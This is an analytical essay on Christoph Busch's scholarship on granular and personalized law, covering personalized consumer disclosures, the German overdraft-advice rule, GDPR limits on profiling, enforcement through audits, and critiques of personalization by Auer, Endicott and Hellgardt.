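# Christoph Busch on granular legal norms and the limits of personalized law

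## Why law treats people as types, and the case for finer rules (2016 to 2018)

Christoph Busch is a professor of European private and commercial law at the University of Osnabrück. He also chairs the Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen, the expert council that advises the German government on consumer policy. Since 2016 he has written about personalized law, in which commands, default rules or information duties differ between individuals according to data about them.

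Personalized law is still mostly a proposal. Karavas and Salihu (2025), in *The Legal Subject in the Society of Singularities*, call it a powerful idea but "not yet a living reality", though they note that Finland already adjusts some penalties to the offender's income and wealth.

### Standard types and standard notices

Busch wrote in *Implementing Personalized Law* (2019) that "to legislate means to generalize". A legislator writes one rule for many cases and so has to treat people who differ as if they were the same. This is called typification. The age of majority, for example, prevents a prudent seventeen-year-old from making most contracts alone but allows a reckless nineteen-year-old to do so.

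EU consumer law has its own type, the average consumer, whom the European Court of Justice described in *Gut Springenheide* (1998) as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The EU's information duties are designed for such a reader. These duties, which lawyers call mandated disclosure, require businesses to tell consumers certain things, usually before a contract or data collection. They rest on the information paradigm, the assumption that people who receive information will make better decisions.

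Disclosure is popular more for political reasons than for its results. Busch explains that people who trust free markets like it because it leaves prices, quality and contract terms alone, while people who care most about consumer autonomy like it because the consumer still decides. But many behavioural studies indicate that most consumers neither read nor understand the notices, and in 2014 the US law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that disclosure does not work and cannot be fixed.

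Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz drew a different conclusion from the same failure. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), which they present as the first comprehensive account of the subject, they argue that the sharpest criticisms of disclosure are criticisms of impersonal disclosure. Those criticisms might not apply to a notice that left out whatever was irrelevant to its reader. They also proposed personalizing default rules, which apply unless the person concerned chooses otherwise. Karavas and Salihu retell one of their examples. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer has to collect goods from the seller's place of business unless the parties agree otherwise. This rule suits a physically disabled buyer badly, and a personalized default would require the seller to deliver to that buyer's home.

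Busch also came to the idea through disclosure. In *The Future of Pre-Contractual Information Duties* (2016), he accepted that the information model of the 1970s was no longer viable, but noted much less agreement about what should replace it. He discussed several regulatory alternatives, ending with the use of Big Data analysis to turn standardized disclosures into personalized ones.

At that stage the proposal concerned one regulatory tool in one field, but the question soon widened. In March 2017 Busch and Alberto De Franceschi, a private-law scholar at the University of Ferrara, held a conference at Villa Vigoni in Italy. Bender (2023) gives its title as "'Granular' Legal Norms: The End of Typification?" in *Grenzen der Personalisierung des Rechts* ("Limits of the personalization of law").

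### The argument of "Granular legal norms"

Busch and De Franceschi gave their own answer in *Granular legal norms* (2018). They argue that Big Data and algorithms could replace impersonal law with "granular legal norms", rules that draw much finer distinctions between people or situations than ordinary law does. Busch explains this reasoning step by step in the first part of his 2019 essay.

Busch starts with the errors that come from treating people as types. Because a type is only an approximation, a rule that relies on one will catch cases it should not (it is overinclusive) and miss cases it should catch (it is underinclusive). The age of majority, for example, restricts a prudent seventeen-year-old unnecessarily and fails to protect a reckless nineteen-year-old.

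Legislators put up with these errors because a more precise system, with rules, exceptions and counter-exceptions, is harder to draft. Businesses and consumers also have more trouble understanding and complying with it, and courts have more trouble applying it. Busch borrows here from Louis Kaplow, a legal economist who modelled the optimal complexity of legal rules in 1995.

Busch attributes these costs to a single cause, the limited human capacity to process information. He and De Franceschi therefore call typification "the answer to an information problem" and "a concession to the imperfections of a legal system administered by humans". If they are right, machines that can process far more information weaken the main reason for keeping rules crude.

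Drawing more distinctions in a rule reduces the cost of its errors but raises the cost of its complexity. The best rule is the one for which the sum of these costs is smallest. Computers reduce the cost of handling each further distinction, so the optimal complexity of law goes up. Busch makes this argument cautiously, prefacing several of the steps with "one could argue".

Cheaper computing lowers *C*, but the case for a higher *n* also assumes that *E* keeps falling as *n* rises. Whether it does depends on how well the data predict whatever the rule is about.

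Personalized rules also create a difficulty for the people who have to follow them. Bender, a critic of the project, describes the traditional obstacle as a double information problem, in which lawmakers did not know enough to write a rule for each person and the public could not have coped with such rules anyway. Data analysis helps lawmakers but does little for the public unless each person also learns in time which rule applies to her. Supporters of personalized law count on near-permanent digital connections for that. Casey and Niblett (2019), who are supporters, write that any such project has to answer two basic questions, which are how lawmakers set a rule's objective and how the personalized rule is communicated.

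Bender's historical sketch partly supports Busch's view that law treats people as types because information is limited, though this is probably not the whole explanation. Medieval law was highly personal: a person's rights depended on church, guild, family, lord and town, and the priest, master or lord who applied the rules usually knew that person's circumstances. Absolutist rulers later wanted their own will to determine decisions throughout their territory, and since they could not foresee every case, their commands had to be general. Bender counts even the Prussian code of 1794, with its more than 19,000 sections, as part of this movement, because it largely disregarded individual traits and applied across the whole state. This fits Busch's account, but Bender also names other causes, among them a rising middle class that wanted to trade regardless of religious denomination or birth,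 and an Enlightenment demand for equality, which critics say general rules still serve.

### Negligence, inheritance and legal certainty

In the 2024 version of *Granular legal norms*, Busch and De Franceschi illustrate the idea with mandatory disclosures, negligence law and inheritance law. Other writers have described how personalization would work in the last two fields.

A court in a negligence case asks whether the defendant took as much care as an ordinary, reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. According to a review on the Oxford Law Blogs, this imaginary person generally does not share the defendant's own characteristics. Ben-Shahar and Porat would replace the "reasonable person" with a "reasonable you", a standard that reflects each individual's circumstances, skill and risks. Bender points out that due care already varies with external conditions such as the weather,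 and that the law personalizes further to the extent that it considers someone's eyesight or special knowledge. A granular rule would consider more such factors and could set the standard before an accident instead of in a judgment afterward.

When a person dies without a will, inheritance law divides the estate by a general default rule. Studies of wills have found that people's wishes vary with age, gender, religion and profession. Karavas and Salihu report that Ben-Shahar and Porat see such data as a basis for personalized inheritance, with a default closer to what each person would probably have chosen. Porat and Strahilevitz had already suggested a way to learn such preferences for contract terms. A small group of people, whom they call guinea pigs, would get a lot of information about the options and plenty of time to consider them. Their choices would then become the defaults for members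 of the public with similar personalities, demographic characteristics and behaviour.

The effects of a wrong prediction are easier to avoid in inheritance law than in negligence law. Someone who dislikes her inheritance default can write a will, if she knows what the default is. A driver can't opt out of the duty of care towards strangers, who also have a stake in that duty.

In the 2024 version, Busch and De Franceschi also make the bolder claim that granular norms could increase individual fairness without reducing legal certainty. Lawyers normally expect to trade one for the other. Under a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, drivers know exactly what is allowed, but the rule fits some of them badly. An open standard, such as "drive with due care", lets a judge fit the decision to the person, but only afterwards, so nobody can be sure of the answer beforehand. A precise rule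 that a computer tailors to each person in advance seems to offer both certainty and individual fairness.

This is plausible for the person who receives the rule, but less clear for everybody else. Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, imagines a motorway on which every driver has a personal speed limit. No one could tell whether another driver was breaking the law or keeping within a personal limit, and Hellgardt expects the road to become more dangerous. The claim therefore seems strongest for cases such as a notice to a single buyer, and weakest where strangers must anticipate one another's conduct. Auer (2024), in *The future of the law*, likewise asks whether a granular conception of law would meet the demand for legal certainty.

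Busch was more guarded when he applied the same reasoning to property. Many legal systems limit the number and content of property rights, so that buyers and lenders do not have to investigate unusual ones. In *Granular Property Law* (2022), he starts from the economic view that a more complex system would reduce legal certainty, and explores whether information technology "could change this equation".

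### How good the predictions have to be

An invented example shows how much depends on *E*, the cost of errors. Suppose 100 customers buy a product and 20 of them need a warning about it. The law can require the seller to warn everyone, require no warning, or require a warning only for customers whom a profile identifies as needing one. The profile is an automated prediction from personal data, assumed to be equally accurate for customers who need the warning and those who do not.

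| Rule | Missed warnings | Needless warnings | Total errors | Total if a missed warning counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Warn no one | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Profile, 90% accurate | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Profile, 60% accurate | 8 | 32 | 40 | 64 |

If all errors count equally, the 90% profile halves the errors of the best uniform rule, and the 60% profile doubles them. A profile with accuracy *q* makes 100 × (1 − *q*) errors per 100 customers, so it beats warning no one only if it is right more than 80% of the time. If only 2 customers in 100 needed the warning, the threshold would be 98%.

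Some errors do more harm than others, though. If a missed warning does four times the harm of a needless one, both uniform rules score 80, and even the 60% profile is an improvement. The better a single rule suits the whole group, the less personalization can add. The table leaves out the cost of collecting the data and running the profile, so a profile would have to be somewhat more accurate than the table suggests to be worth using.

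Busch's argument depends on accurate predictions, which powerful computers alone do not guarantee. A profile is itself a kind of type, since it treats a customer like other people with similar data. Bender considers some approximation errors unavoidable in any such system. He adds that even a law tailored to each individual would have to sort conduct into a few outcomes, such as damages or no damages.

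### Finer categories or a rule for each person

Busch uses "granular" and "personalized" almost interchangeably. In 2018, he and De Franceschi described a more personalized law based on granular legal norms, and in 2019 Busch used the phrase "granularized or personalized legal rules". The summary of their handbook, *Algorithmic Regulation and Personalized Law* (2022), also gives "granular law" and "personalized law" as two names for the same literature.

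Hellgardt distinguishes personalized law from granular law. He attributes to Ben-Shahar the ambition of giving each person an individual rule based on criteria such as income, employment, personality and past behaviour. He uses "granular law" to mean dividing the broad categories of legislation into finer and finer subcategories. Bender makes a similar distinction between personalization in the wide sense, where the law takes more factors into account, and in the narrow sense, where it tailors the rule to a single individual. He avoids "granular" because to him it suggests that categories dissolve altogether, which is nearly the opposite of what Hellgardt means.

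German law already separates consumer building contracts from other building contracts, and building contracts from other contracts for work. Legislators could add many more such categories and still publish rules that anyone can look up. A rule for one person, however, requires data about that person and, in practice, a machine to apply it. Busch's argument from over- and underinclusiveness supports moving away from crude types, but it does not settle how far to go, so someone can consistently accept different rules for twenty kinds of consumer and reject a separate rule for each person.

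## How personalized consumer information would work, and what privacy law allows (2019)

In *Implementing Personalized Law*, Busch examines how personalized disclosure would work in an online shop, at a bank and under European privacy law. He compares it with mass customization in manufacturing, which lets buyers choose the colours and components of a mass-produced product. His examples require increasingly intimate data, from the type of computer a buyer uses to the buyer's personality.

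### What a seller could tell each buyer

EU law requires online sellers to tell buyers which hardware and software a digital product works with. Sellers usually name the operating system version the product needs, which is little help to someone who doesn't know which version she has. Since the shop's software can often detect her device, Busch suggests a notice telling her that the product works with the computer she is using. Details about other systems would move to a second layer that she can open. The shop needs no record of her past behaviour to do this. The second layer matters because the notice could mislead someone who uses an office computer to buy software for her home computer.

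Personalizing information about travel insurance would require more data. When a credit card company offers a customer a policy, it has to describe the policy's main characteristics. Busch would have the company check the customer's card records first. If they show regular trips to Iraq or Libya, and the policy excludes those countries, the company would have to display the exclusion prominently. He also cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's suggestion that if a customer often returns goods after the deadline for withdrawing from a purchase, the seller should have to highlight that deadline the next time she orders.

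Busch gives the example of the US retailer Target, whose analysts tried to identify pregnant customers. They found that pregnant women tended to buy certain nutritional supplements in the first trimester, unscented lotion in the second and hand sanitizer close to the due date. Target used these patterns to send advertising and coupons, because new parents often change where they shop. Busch asks whether a retailer that predicts a customer is pregnant should also have to use that prediction for her benefit, by warning her when she orders alcohol or raw cheese.

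Busch concedes that this may seem "a little bit creepy and overly paternalistic", and he does not propose that the law should require it. He claims that the law *could* require it, which it could not have done a few years earlier, and that somebody therefore has to decide where to draw the line. He calls that a policy question and gives no general test for answering it. Even correctly inferring a pregnancy from a customer's purchases carries risks. She may have had a miscarriage since making them, or she may share her account with someone she hasn't told about the pregnancy.

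Busch applies the same approach to privacy notices. In experiments, shorter notices and simple labels have done little to improve people's understanding, and people differ in which data they mind sharing and for what purpose. In one study he cites, researchers asked users how they felt about various kinds of data collection and, after three answers from a user, could predict her other answers with 88% accuracy. A company could group users by such preferences and show each group the information it cares about most. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, said in 2018 that companies may offer information specific to the individual's position. But even a well-chosen notice leaves the user to decide, and Busch expects automated assistants to take over many of these decisions in homes and cities full of sensors.

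### The overdraft example

Busch gives numbers for only one example, which starts from an existing German rule. Overdrafts are easy to use and expensive, so since 2016 German banks have had to offer advice to customers who rely on them heavily. His essay cites § 504(1) of the German Civil Code for this duty, but it is in § 504a(1). The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Wohnimmobilienkreditrichtlinie* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2016), which implemented an EU directive on home loans, added that section.

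Under § 504a, the bank must make the offer when a customer has used the overdraft without interruption for six months and has used more than 75% of the agreed limit on average. If she accepts, the bank must discuss cheaper alternatives and the consequences of staying overdrawn, in person or remotely. If she doesn't, it must repeat the offer whenever the conditions are met again, unless she expressly asks it to stop.

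Busch calls this a crude example of a personalized financial health warning, because it singles out a vulnerable group using data the bank already holds. He then suggests refining it by personality. For extraverted customers on low incomes, the threshold might be 60% instead of 75%, or the period three months instead of six. With an overdraft limit of €2,000, the rules would compare as follows.

| Rule | Average overdraft | Period of use |
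|---|---|---|
| § 504a, for all customers | more than €1,500 | 6 months |
| Lower threshold for low-income extraverts | more than €1,200 | 6 months |
| Shorter period for low-income extraverts | more than €1,500 | 3 months |

Suppose that two customers, an extravert and an introvert, have the same low income and have each been overdrawn by an average of €1,300 for six months. At present neither gets an offer. With the 60% threshold, only the extravert would get one.

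The difference is based on a 2017 study by the psychologists Blaine Landis and Joe Gladstone. They sorted people's spending into categories by social status, with foreign air travel and golf near the top and pawnbrokers and discount stores near the bottom. Among people with low incomes, extraverts spent more on high-status things than introverts did. Landis suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Low-Income Extraverts Spend More on Status Than Introverted Peers* that the extraverts are compensating for their low income. Busch adds that the pattern held after the researchers controlled for demographic, financial and other personality variables, and infers that extraverts seem more likely to behave in ways that prolong their financial hardship.

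The study is weak support for giving a particular person a different legal position. It describes an average difference between groups, and many extraverts on low incomes will not fit that pattern. It also measured status spending, whereas the rule concerns long-term overdrafts and assumes that earlier advice would help. The researchers wanted further work on whether the relationship was causal and held for the whole UK population.

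The bank also has better evidence than personality, since it could look directly at a customer's spending or overdraft. Busch suggests that it could infer personality from the bank account, or from Facebook or Instagram. But inferring extraversion from her spending, and then using extraversion to predict her spending, adds an unnecessary step. Gladstone later co-wrote a study of whether spending records reveal personality. Neuroscience News' *Your spending data may reveal aspects of your personality* quotes the study's call for policymakers to protect people against abuse of such predictions.

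A group correlation can still be good enough when mistakes do little harm, and an unwanted offer of advice seems to do little. But in that case the legislator could lower the threshold for everybody and do without the personality profiles. Personalizing the trigger makes sense only if needless offers do some harm, which they may. While § 504a was still a draft, the German consumer federation vzbv (2015) warned against pushing consumers into talks with banks, which have an economic interest in them. It pointed out that replacing an overdraft with a loan can even increase a customer's debt if she does not also manage her budget better. The credit terms hardly improve either, often because the bank sells expensive insurance along with the loan. These risks are a reason to target the offers well, and extraversion seems a poor basis for doing so.

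German lawmakers have not taken up the idea. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), a reform of consumer credit law, leaves the trigger in § 504a unchanged and only tightens the duty to refer customers to debt advice. Lenders may personalize credit offers through automated processing of personal data, but the act requires them to tell borrowers in a standard disclosure when they have done so.

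### Learning from feedback

A personalized notice can be no better than the data and algorithm behind it. Busch gives the example of a reader interested in sociology who buys *Love as Passion*, a work of social theory by Niklas Luhmann, and then keeps getting Amazon recommendations for erotic literature.

Busch therefore wants personalized disclosure to be a learning system whose content changes as evidence comes in. Businesses could ask some customers whether a notice was helpful, as online shops already do with product reviews. They could also run randomized trials, showing different versions to randomly chosen customers and comparing the results. Companies such as Google and Facebook do this every day to improve their products. Businesses would also update each person's notices as her life changes. If a customer's purchases suggested a gluten intolerance, for example, warnings about gluten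 would become more visible.

Feedback is also Busch's reply to a deeper criticism. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had accused supporters of disclosure of thinking they know better than consumers what consumers need. Busch connects this with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who warned in his 1974 Nobel lecture against the "pretence of knowledge", the belief that planners know enough to shape society as they like. Busch accepts that the warning applies to personalized notices too, since whoever designs the algorithm has to assume what is relevant to whom. Feedback is meant to let the people concerned correct those assumptions.

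It seems a good answer to part of the problem. Customers can say which notices annoy them, but a customer who never saw a warning she needed can't report that it was missing. Randomized trials can detect such omissions if somebody measures what happened afterwards, such as how many customers bought insurance that did not cover their trip. Somebody still has to choose that measure, and a business left to choose for itself might well prefer the version that sells most. Busch points to work by the law professor Lauren Willis, who would judge businesses by whether their customers understand what they are buying. Under that approach, the seller would at least no longer choose the measure.

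### People who change their behaviour

Feedback depends on people's data reflecting what they are like. In *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) argue that personalized law would often give people reason to misrepresent themselves. They distinguish three responses: people may give regulators false or incomplete information, act in ways that disguise their characteristics, or do something harmful because the rule encourages it (moral hazard).

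Their example of moral hazard is a system that measures everyone's health perfectly and gives liver transplants to the sickest patients first. Bob, who has a bad liver, drinks a bottle of champagne to move up the queue. He may gain, but everyone else in the queue loses, and a cruder rule of first come, first served would have given him no reason to drink. Their example of disguise is an Uber customer who looks up her usual route several times without booking. If Uber offers lower prices to customers who seem price-sensitive, she can use these searches to appear more price-sensitive than she is.

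Barry and colleagues conclude that a perfectly tailored rule works as designed only if nobody it governs can gain by changing their behaviour, a condition economists call incentive compatibility. They think this condition is exceedingly difficult to meet. Regulators also face limits, including privacy rules that keep data from them and a democratic duty of transparency that helps people work out how to game the system. Barry and colleagues still expect personalized law to be a valuable tool, though not a cure-all.

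This applies less to Busch's proposal than to most personalized law, at least on the consumer's side. Barry and colleagues observe that customers rarely resist personalized products, because they want a good match, and the same should hold for useful information. Consumers won't stay overdrawn for six months just to be offered advice. Some people might hide things, either to avoid a notice, for example by paying cash for wine, or because they fear that a bank that classes them as vulnerable will lend them less.

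The business has a stronger motive to manipulate the process, since a good warning may cost it a sale or some overdraft interest. In Busch's model, the company that has to give the warning also holds the data and runs the algorithm, so it could interpret the data in its own favour or keep the profile too vague to trigger a duty to warn. This is one reason he thinks authorities would have to audit the algorithms.

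### What the GDPR allows

Personalized disclosure relies on profiling, so Busch asks whether using it to protect privacy would itself threaten privacy. Personalized law is supposed to resolve the conflict between legal certainty and individual fairness, but he worries that it might only replace that conflict with one between fairness and privacy.

Busch examines the proposal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR does not prohibit profiling as such, but as Busch reads it, the EU or a member state would first have to pass a law permitting the collection of data to personalize disclosures. A worthy purpose alone would not allow a business to reuse its advertising data this way.

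The next obstacle is Article 22(1), which gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, including those based on a profile, that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A notice that a program runs on a buyer's computer hardly has such an effect. The overdraft rule is different because the profile would determine whether the bank must offer the customer advice. For cases that fall under Article 22, Busch relies on the exception in Article 22(2)(b), which lets EU or national law authorize automated decisions if it also protects the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

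Sensitive data are harder to accommodate. Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Purchases of lotion and supplements are not in themselves health data, but a pregnancy prediction based on them is about health. Busch thinks the provision's broad wording could cover such sensitive inferences from harmless data. He concludes that personalized disclosures would often need the consumer's explicit consent. The GDPR has a second exception, which he does not discuss, for laws that serve a substantial public interest. A legislator might invoke it for serious dangers, but probably not for a food warning such as one about cheese.

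The Court of Justice has since read these rules broadly. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, it held that a credit agency's automated score can be a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it. It also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects. A firm that sold banks a ready-made vulnerability score might therefore come under Article 22 too. In 2022, the Court held that data are sensitive even if they reveal someone's sexual orientation only indirectly, and in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) it treated online pharmacy orders for non-prescription medicines as health data. The last two rulings support Busch's cautious reading on sensitive inferences.

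Germany has used the opening for national law that Busch identified, though for credit scores and not for disclosures. A 2026 act in the Bundesgesetzblatt added § 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, effective 20 November 2026. The section permits certain automated scores that predict a person's behaviour to be used in decisions about a contract with her. The scores may not use payments into and out of bank accounts or personal data from social networks, the two sources from which he thought a bank might infer extraversion. The section does not regulate information duties, so it probably would not forbid his overdraft rule, but it suggests that German lawmakers would be reluctant to let banks use such data for that rule.

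Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed a reform of the GDPR. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise text appears to drop that change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the next step is to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the old wording applies for now.

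### The double opt-in

Busch would ask for consumers' consent even where the GDPR does not require it. Depending on how much they value their privacy, consumers could accept profiling and get personalized information, or refuse it and get standard information that is less relevant to them.

Busch then considers giving businesses a choice as well. A business would have to personalize its disclosures only if it already collects the relevant data for other purposes, such as targeted advertising. A business that does not profile its customers could keep using standard notices. Personalization would thus require a double opt-in, by the consumer and the business. He also describes this as a sliding scale, on which "a more granular consumer profile means more granular disclosure".

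The principle has some appeal because it addresses the complaint that companies study their customers closely to sell to them but ignore what they have learned when warning them. It also makes profiling slightly more expensive, which gives a business that gains little from it a reason to stop. And nobody would have to build new databases to improve notices.

That last advantage is hard to reconcile with the overdraft example. Few banks have reason to record how extraverted their customers are, and under the double opt-in, a bank that does not already do so would not have to give a personalized warning. Busch remarks that the bank could gather the data from Facebook or Instagram, but that fits a more demanding scheme than the one he settles on.

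A consumer who refuses personalized notices to protect her privacy is no worse off than before, as long as the standard notice stays as good as it is today. But the business might have another legal ground for profiling her for advertising, and she could then get targeted offers but only standard warnings. Requests for consent may also fail to reach the people who need help most, since a customer who has ignored her bank's letters for six months is unlikely to read a request for consent to personalized ones.

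## Enforcement, equality and legitimacy: the dispute over personalized law (2019 to 2026)

Busch's main reservation about personalized law is that it would be hard to enforce. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a business has met a duty that differs from customer to customer, and he thinks public authorities would have to take over work that consumer groups and competitors now do. Other scholars have raised more basic objections about equality, freedom and the nature of law. By 2026 Busch had moved somewhat closer to their views.

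### Who can check a personalized notice

At present, an authority such as the US Federal Trade Commission can check a seller's notice against the list of items the law requires. EU law prescribes standard forms for consumer credit and mortgages, which makes the comparison easier. In Germany, competitors and consumer associations also enforce these disclosure duties. They don't need access to the seller's files, because every customer gets the same notice and anyone can read it.

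A personalized notice is different because its text doesn't show whether the company complied. In the travel insurance example, suppose that the policy excludes Libya and that a customer who often goes there gets a notice without a prominent warning. If the card company never analysed where she travels, the double opt-in would probably excuse it. If it knew about her trips and ignored them, that would be a breach. If it examined her records and wrongly concluded that she was not a regular traveller, whether it is in breach depends on how accurate the law expects it to be.

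According to Busch, an inspector would therefore have to find out whether the business used the data it had and drew the right conclusions. He expects this to be "much more difficult and maybe even impossible" for private bodies such as consumer organizations. An association could still make test purchases with different customer profiles, or ask volunteers to request their own data under the GDPR and compare it with the notices they received. These methods might show that something was wrong, but often not what the company had inferred, and a competitor would usually have even less information.

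Busch concludes that personalized law probably needs some form of public enforcement. An authority would regularly audit the algorithms to check whether they use the criteria laid down by law, and would examine the underlying data for validity and bias. He does not say how many errors an algorithm may make before it fails the audit. The threshold matters because even a good profile misjudges some customers, so an authority could hardly treat each wrong notice as a breach and would have to judge the system as a whole. A customer who was not given a warning she needed might then have no remedy if the company had passed its audit.

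### "Perfect enforcement"

Verstein (2019), writing for the same Chicago symposium as Busch, observed that scholars had said comparatively little about who would make personalized laws and who would enforce them. Busch took up the question of enforcement in "Algorithmic Regulation and (Im)Perfect Enforcement in the Personalized Economy", the last chapter of the handbook he edited with De Franceschi (Bloomsbury, 2021).

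Perfect enforcement is the hope that a machine able to write a rule for every situation can also ensure that people follow it. Barry and colleagues describe the supporters' vision as a "legal utopia" in which every set of facts gets society's preferred legal treatment in real time. In an essay on perfect lawmaking and perfect legal compliance, Guenther adds that AI could steer people towards obeying a rule at the moment it applies. In the abstract of his chapter, Busch (2020) calls perfect enforcement a "false promise" and warns against confusing it with the benefits of personalization. He argues that personalized rules may even be harder to enforce than uniform ones.

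The chapter applies personalization to information on digital marketplaces, discrimination in the sharing economy and traffic in smart cities. The last two seem even harder for outsiders to check. A single refusal by a host on a room-rental platform is weak evidence of discrimination, and usually only the platform can see whether that host refuses guests of one ethnic group more often than others. In city traffic, the best route for one driver depends on the routes other drivers take, so an inspector could not judge the instruction given to one driver without knowing those given to the others.

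Busch treats personalized law as a form of algorithmic regulation and argues that it needs a legal framework that holds the operators of algorithms accountable. Similar demands have since appeared in other fields. *Personalized Competition Law*, a contribution to a 2025 workshop in Hong Kong, argues that tailoring competition rules to particular firms and sectors requires documentation of how their algorithms work, so that authorities can audit them.

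Audits check whether a business follows a personalized rule, but they do not settle whether the law should contain such rules at all. Busch and De Franceschi devoted a whole part of their handbook to that question, under the title "Critique and Theoretical Perspectives".

### Profiles, groups and consent

Marietta Auer, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, is one of the critics in that part. Her chapter in *Algorithmic Regulation and Personalized Law* begins with a section on "The Inevitability of Legal Typification". There is a good case that typification is inevitable, because any rule has to select some facts about a person and ignore the rest, and an algorithm does the same with more facts. In another chapter, Hans-W. Micklitz, a scholar of consumer law, asks whether data analysis leads to "de- or re-typification", meaning whether it removes types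 or only creates new ones.

Busch can accept much of this. In 2019 he claimed that finer rules could reduce the errors of crude types, not that they would remove them. But his wording sometimes implied more. The 2017 conference asked about "the end of typification", and he asks about its "demise" in a heading of his handbook chapter. If types are unavoidable, the useful question is which types the law should use and who chooses them.

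In *Autonomy by Algorithm* (2022), Auer distrusts the types that algorithms produce. Her example is customer lifetime value, a company's estimate of what a customer will be worth to it over the customer's whole life. Customers with high scores get better service. Shops have always favoured good customers, but a customer could once win over a trader by getting to know him. A score relies on criteria such as gender, race, place of residence and financial history, most of which customers cannot change by behaving differently. Their treatment therefore looks individual but rests on statistics about the groups they belong to.

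Auer thinks that this also weakens the law's usual protections. Someone who complains of discrimination normally points to a person who discriminated, but an algorithm can disadvantage women in credit or employment without anyone intending it. Individual consent also protects people less, because a company learns its patterns from the whole population and then needs only a few facts about a new customer to classify her. The study that Busch cites with approval, which predicted users' privacy preferences from a few answers, illustrates the problem. Auer adds that refusing to share data is hardly a free choice if it shuts people out of ordinary social life.

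The objection about discrimination has a fairly good reply. EU equality law already covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and claimants do not have to prove intent. They often lack evidence, but the data audits Busch proposes could provide it by comparing results for thousands of customers, whereas each customer sees only her own. Audits would also make it easier to hold the company responsible, whoever wrote the code.

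Busch's reply on consent is weaker. Under his opt-in, a customer who refuses profiling keeps the standard notice, so consent has some practical effect. But her refusal does not stop the company from using other people's data to draw conclusions about her for other purposes. In 2019 Busch also doubted that people could keep making so many decisions about their data. This criticism differs from Auer's, but it too weakens the case for relying on consent.

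### Whether personalized law is still law

Timothy Endicott, a professor of English law at Oxford, makes a more basic objection. In *Law is Impersonal* (2022), he argues that law is impersonal by nature, whereas Porat and Strahilevitz had treated its impersonality as a regrettable fact that technology could change. In his view, law consists of general norms for a community, so giving each person her own norms would replace law with something else.

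Endicott does not object to finer rules, though. Ben-Shahar and Porat imagine a driver who is fined $97 for parking and learns that a friend with a lower income paid $39. Endicott points out that a general rule can produce this result by setting a basic fine and multiplying it by 2.5 for people in the upper income band. He would welcome such a rule if the authorities could run it properly. He also much prefers the UK income tax, with its many rates and allowances, to a poll tax that charges everyone the same.

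Endicott rejects a tax without such rules, in which a computer analyzes each person's spending to calculate how much she can afford. This might measure ability to pay better than income does, but the only reason for the taxpayer's bill would be the "unregulated say-so of the machine". He thinks a government that cannot explain its demands is no longer a responsible government.

Endicott also rejects Ben-Shahar and Porat's comparison with personalized medicine. A doctor treats one patient at a time and gains nothing from treating all of them alike, except perhaps lower costs. Laws often have to be uniform to achieve their purpose, as with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Endicott gives a single voting age as another example. People mature at different rates, but he thinks it would be arbitrary for the state to decide from someone's data whether she was mature enough to vote.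 Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that personalization could damage rights whose value depends on equal participation.

Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law*, give a longer version of this argument and list Busch's 2019 essay among the proposals they are answering. They admit that general rules are over- and underinclusive and to that extent arbitrary, which is Busch's starting point. But they think replacing such rules with personalized ones is legitimate only if it is compatible with two principles. The principle of private agency requires the state to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves. The principle of public agency requires officials and institutions to act for reasons they can show to the community.

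Busch does not seem to have answered them directly, but his proposal for disclosures does quite well on the first principle, because a notice leaves the decision to the consumer, unlike a personal command or tax demand. Whether it meets the second depends on how the legislator writes the duty. The legislator could require card companies to display an exclusion prominently whenever a customer's records show three trips to an excluded country within two years. That would be a general rule that anyone can read and criticize. If the law only required companies to give each customer whatever information their algorithm selected as relevant, the legislator would have left the real decision to the companies.

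The lower overdraft threshold for extraverts is a harder case. It is general in form, because it applies to every customer in the group. But a customer would not know whether the bank's model had classified her as an extravert, and she could hardly contest the classification. So to meet Endicott's concern, a rule must be worded generally, and the people it covers must also be able to understand why it applies to them.

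### What uniform rules do for other people

Even a rule that each person understands may burden others. Hellgardt examines this by separating three functions of law: providing tools such as contracts and marriage, balancing conflicting private interests, and regulating behaviour for the public good. He sees some advantages in personalization for the first and third functions. For instance, an authority could concentrate its checks on likely offenders and leave other people alone. His strongest criticisms concern the balancing of private interests.

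A rule that balances interests always involves at least two parties. If the law adapts it to the needs of only one of them, the other may end up worse off. Hellgardt therefore thinks that such personalization is justifiable only if it takes both sides into account, which quickly becomes complicated. Two parties to a contract, for example, must be subject to the same default rules. If each had different ones, the parties would have to negotiate terms to fill the gaps, and the more sophisticated party would impose its own standard terms.

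Hellgardt argues that consumer protection involves a cross-subsidy, because many consumers who could look after themselves get the same protection as everyone else and pay for it through slightly higher prices. Suppose that a right to return goods costs a seller €200 for every 100 customers, and that only 20 of them ever need it. If the seller spreads the cost over all 100, each pays €2. If the law removed the right from the 80 who don't need it, and the seller charged the full cost to the other 20, those 20 would each pay €10. Hellgardt describes this result as redistribution from the bottom up, because the people who gained would mostly be the stronger consumers.

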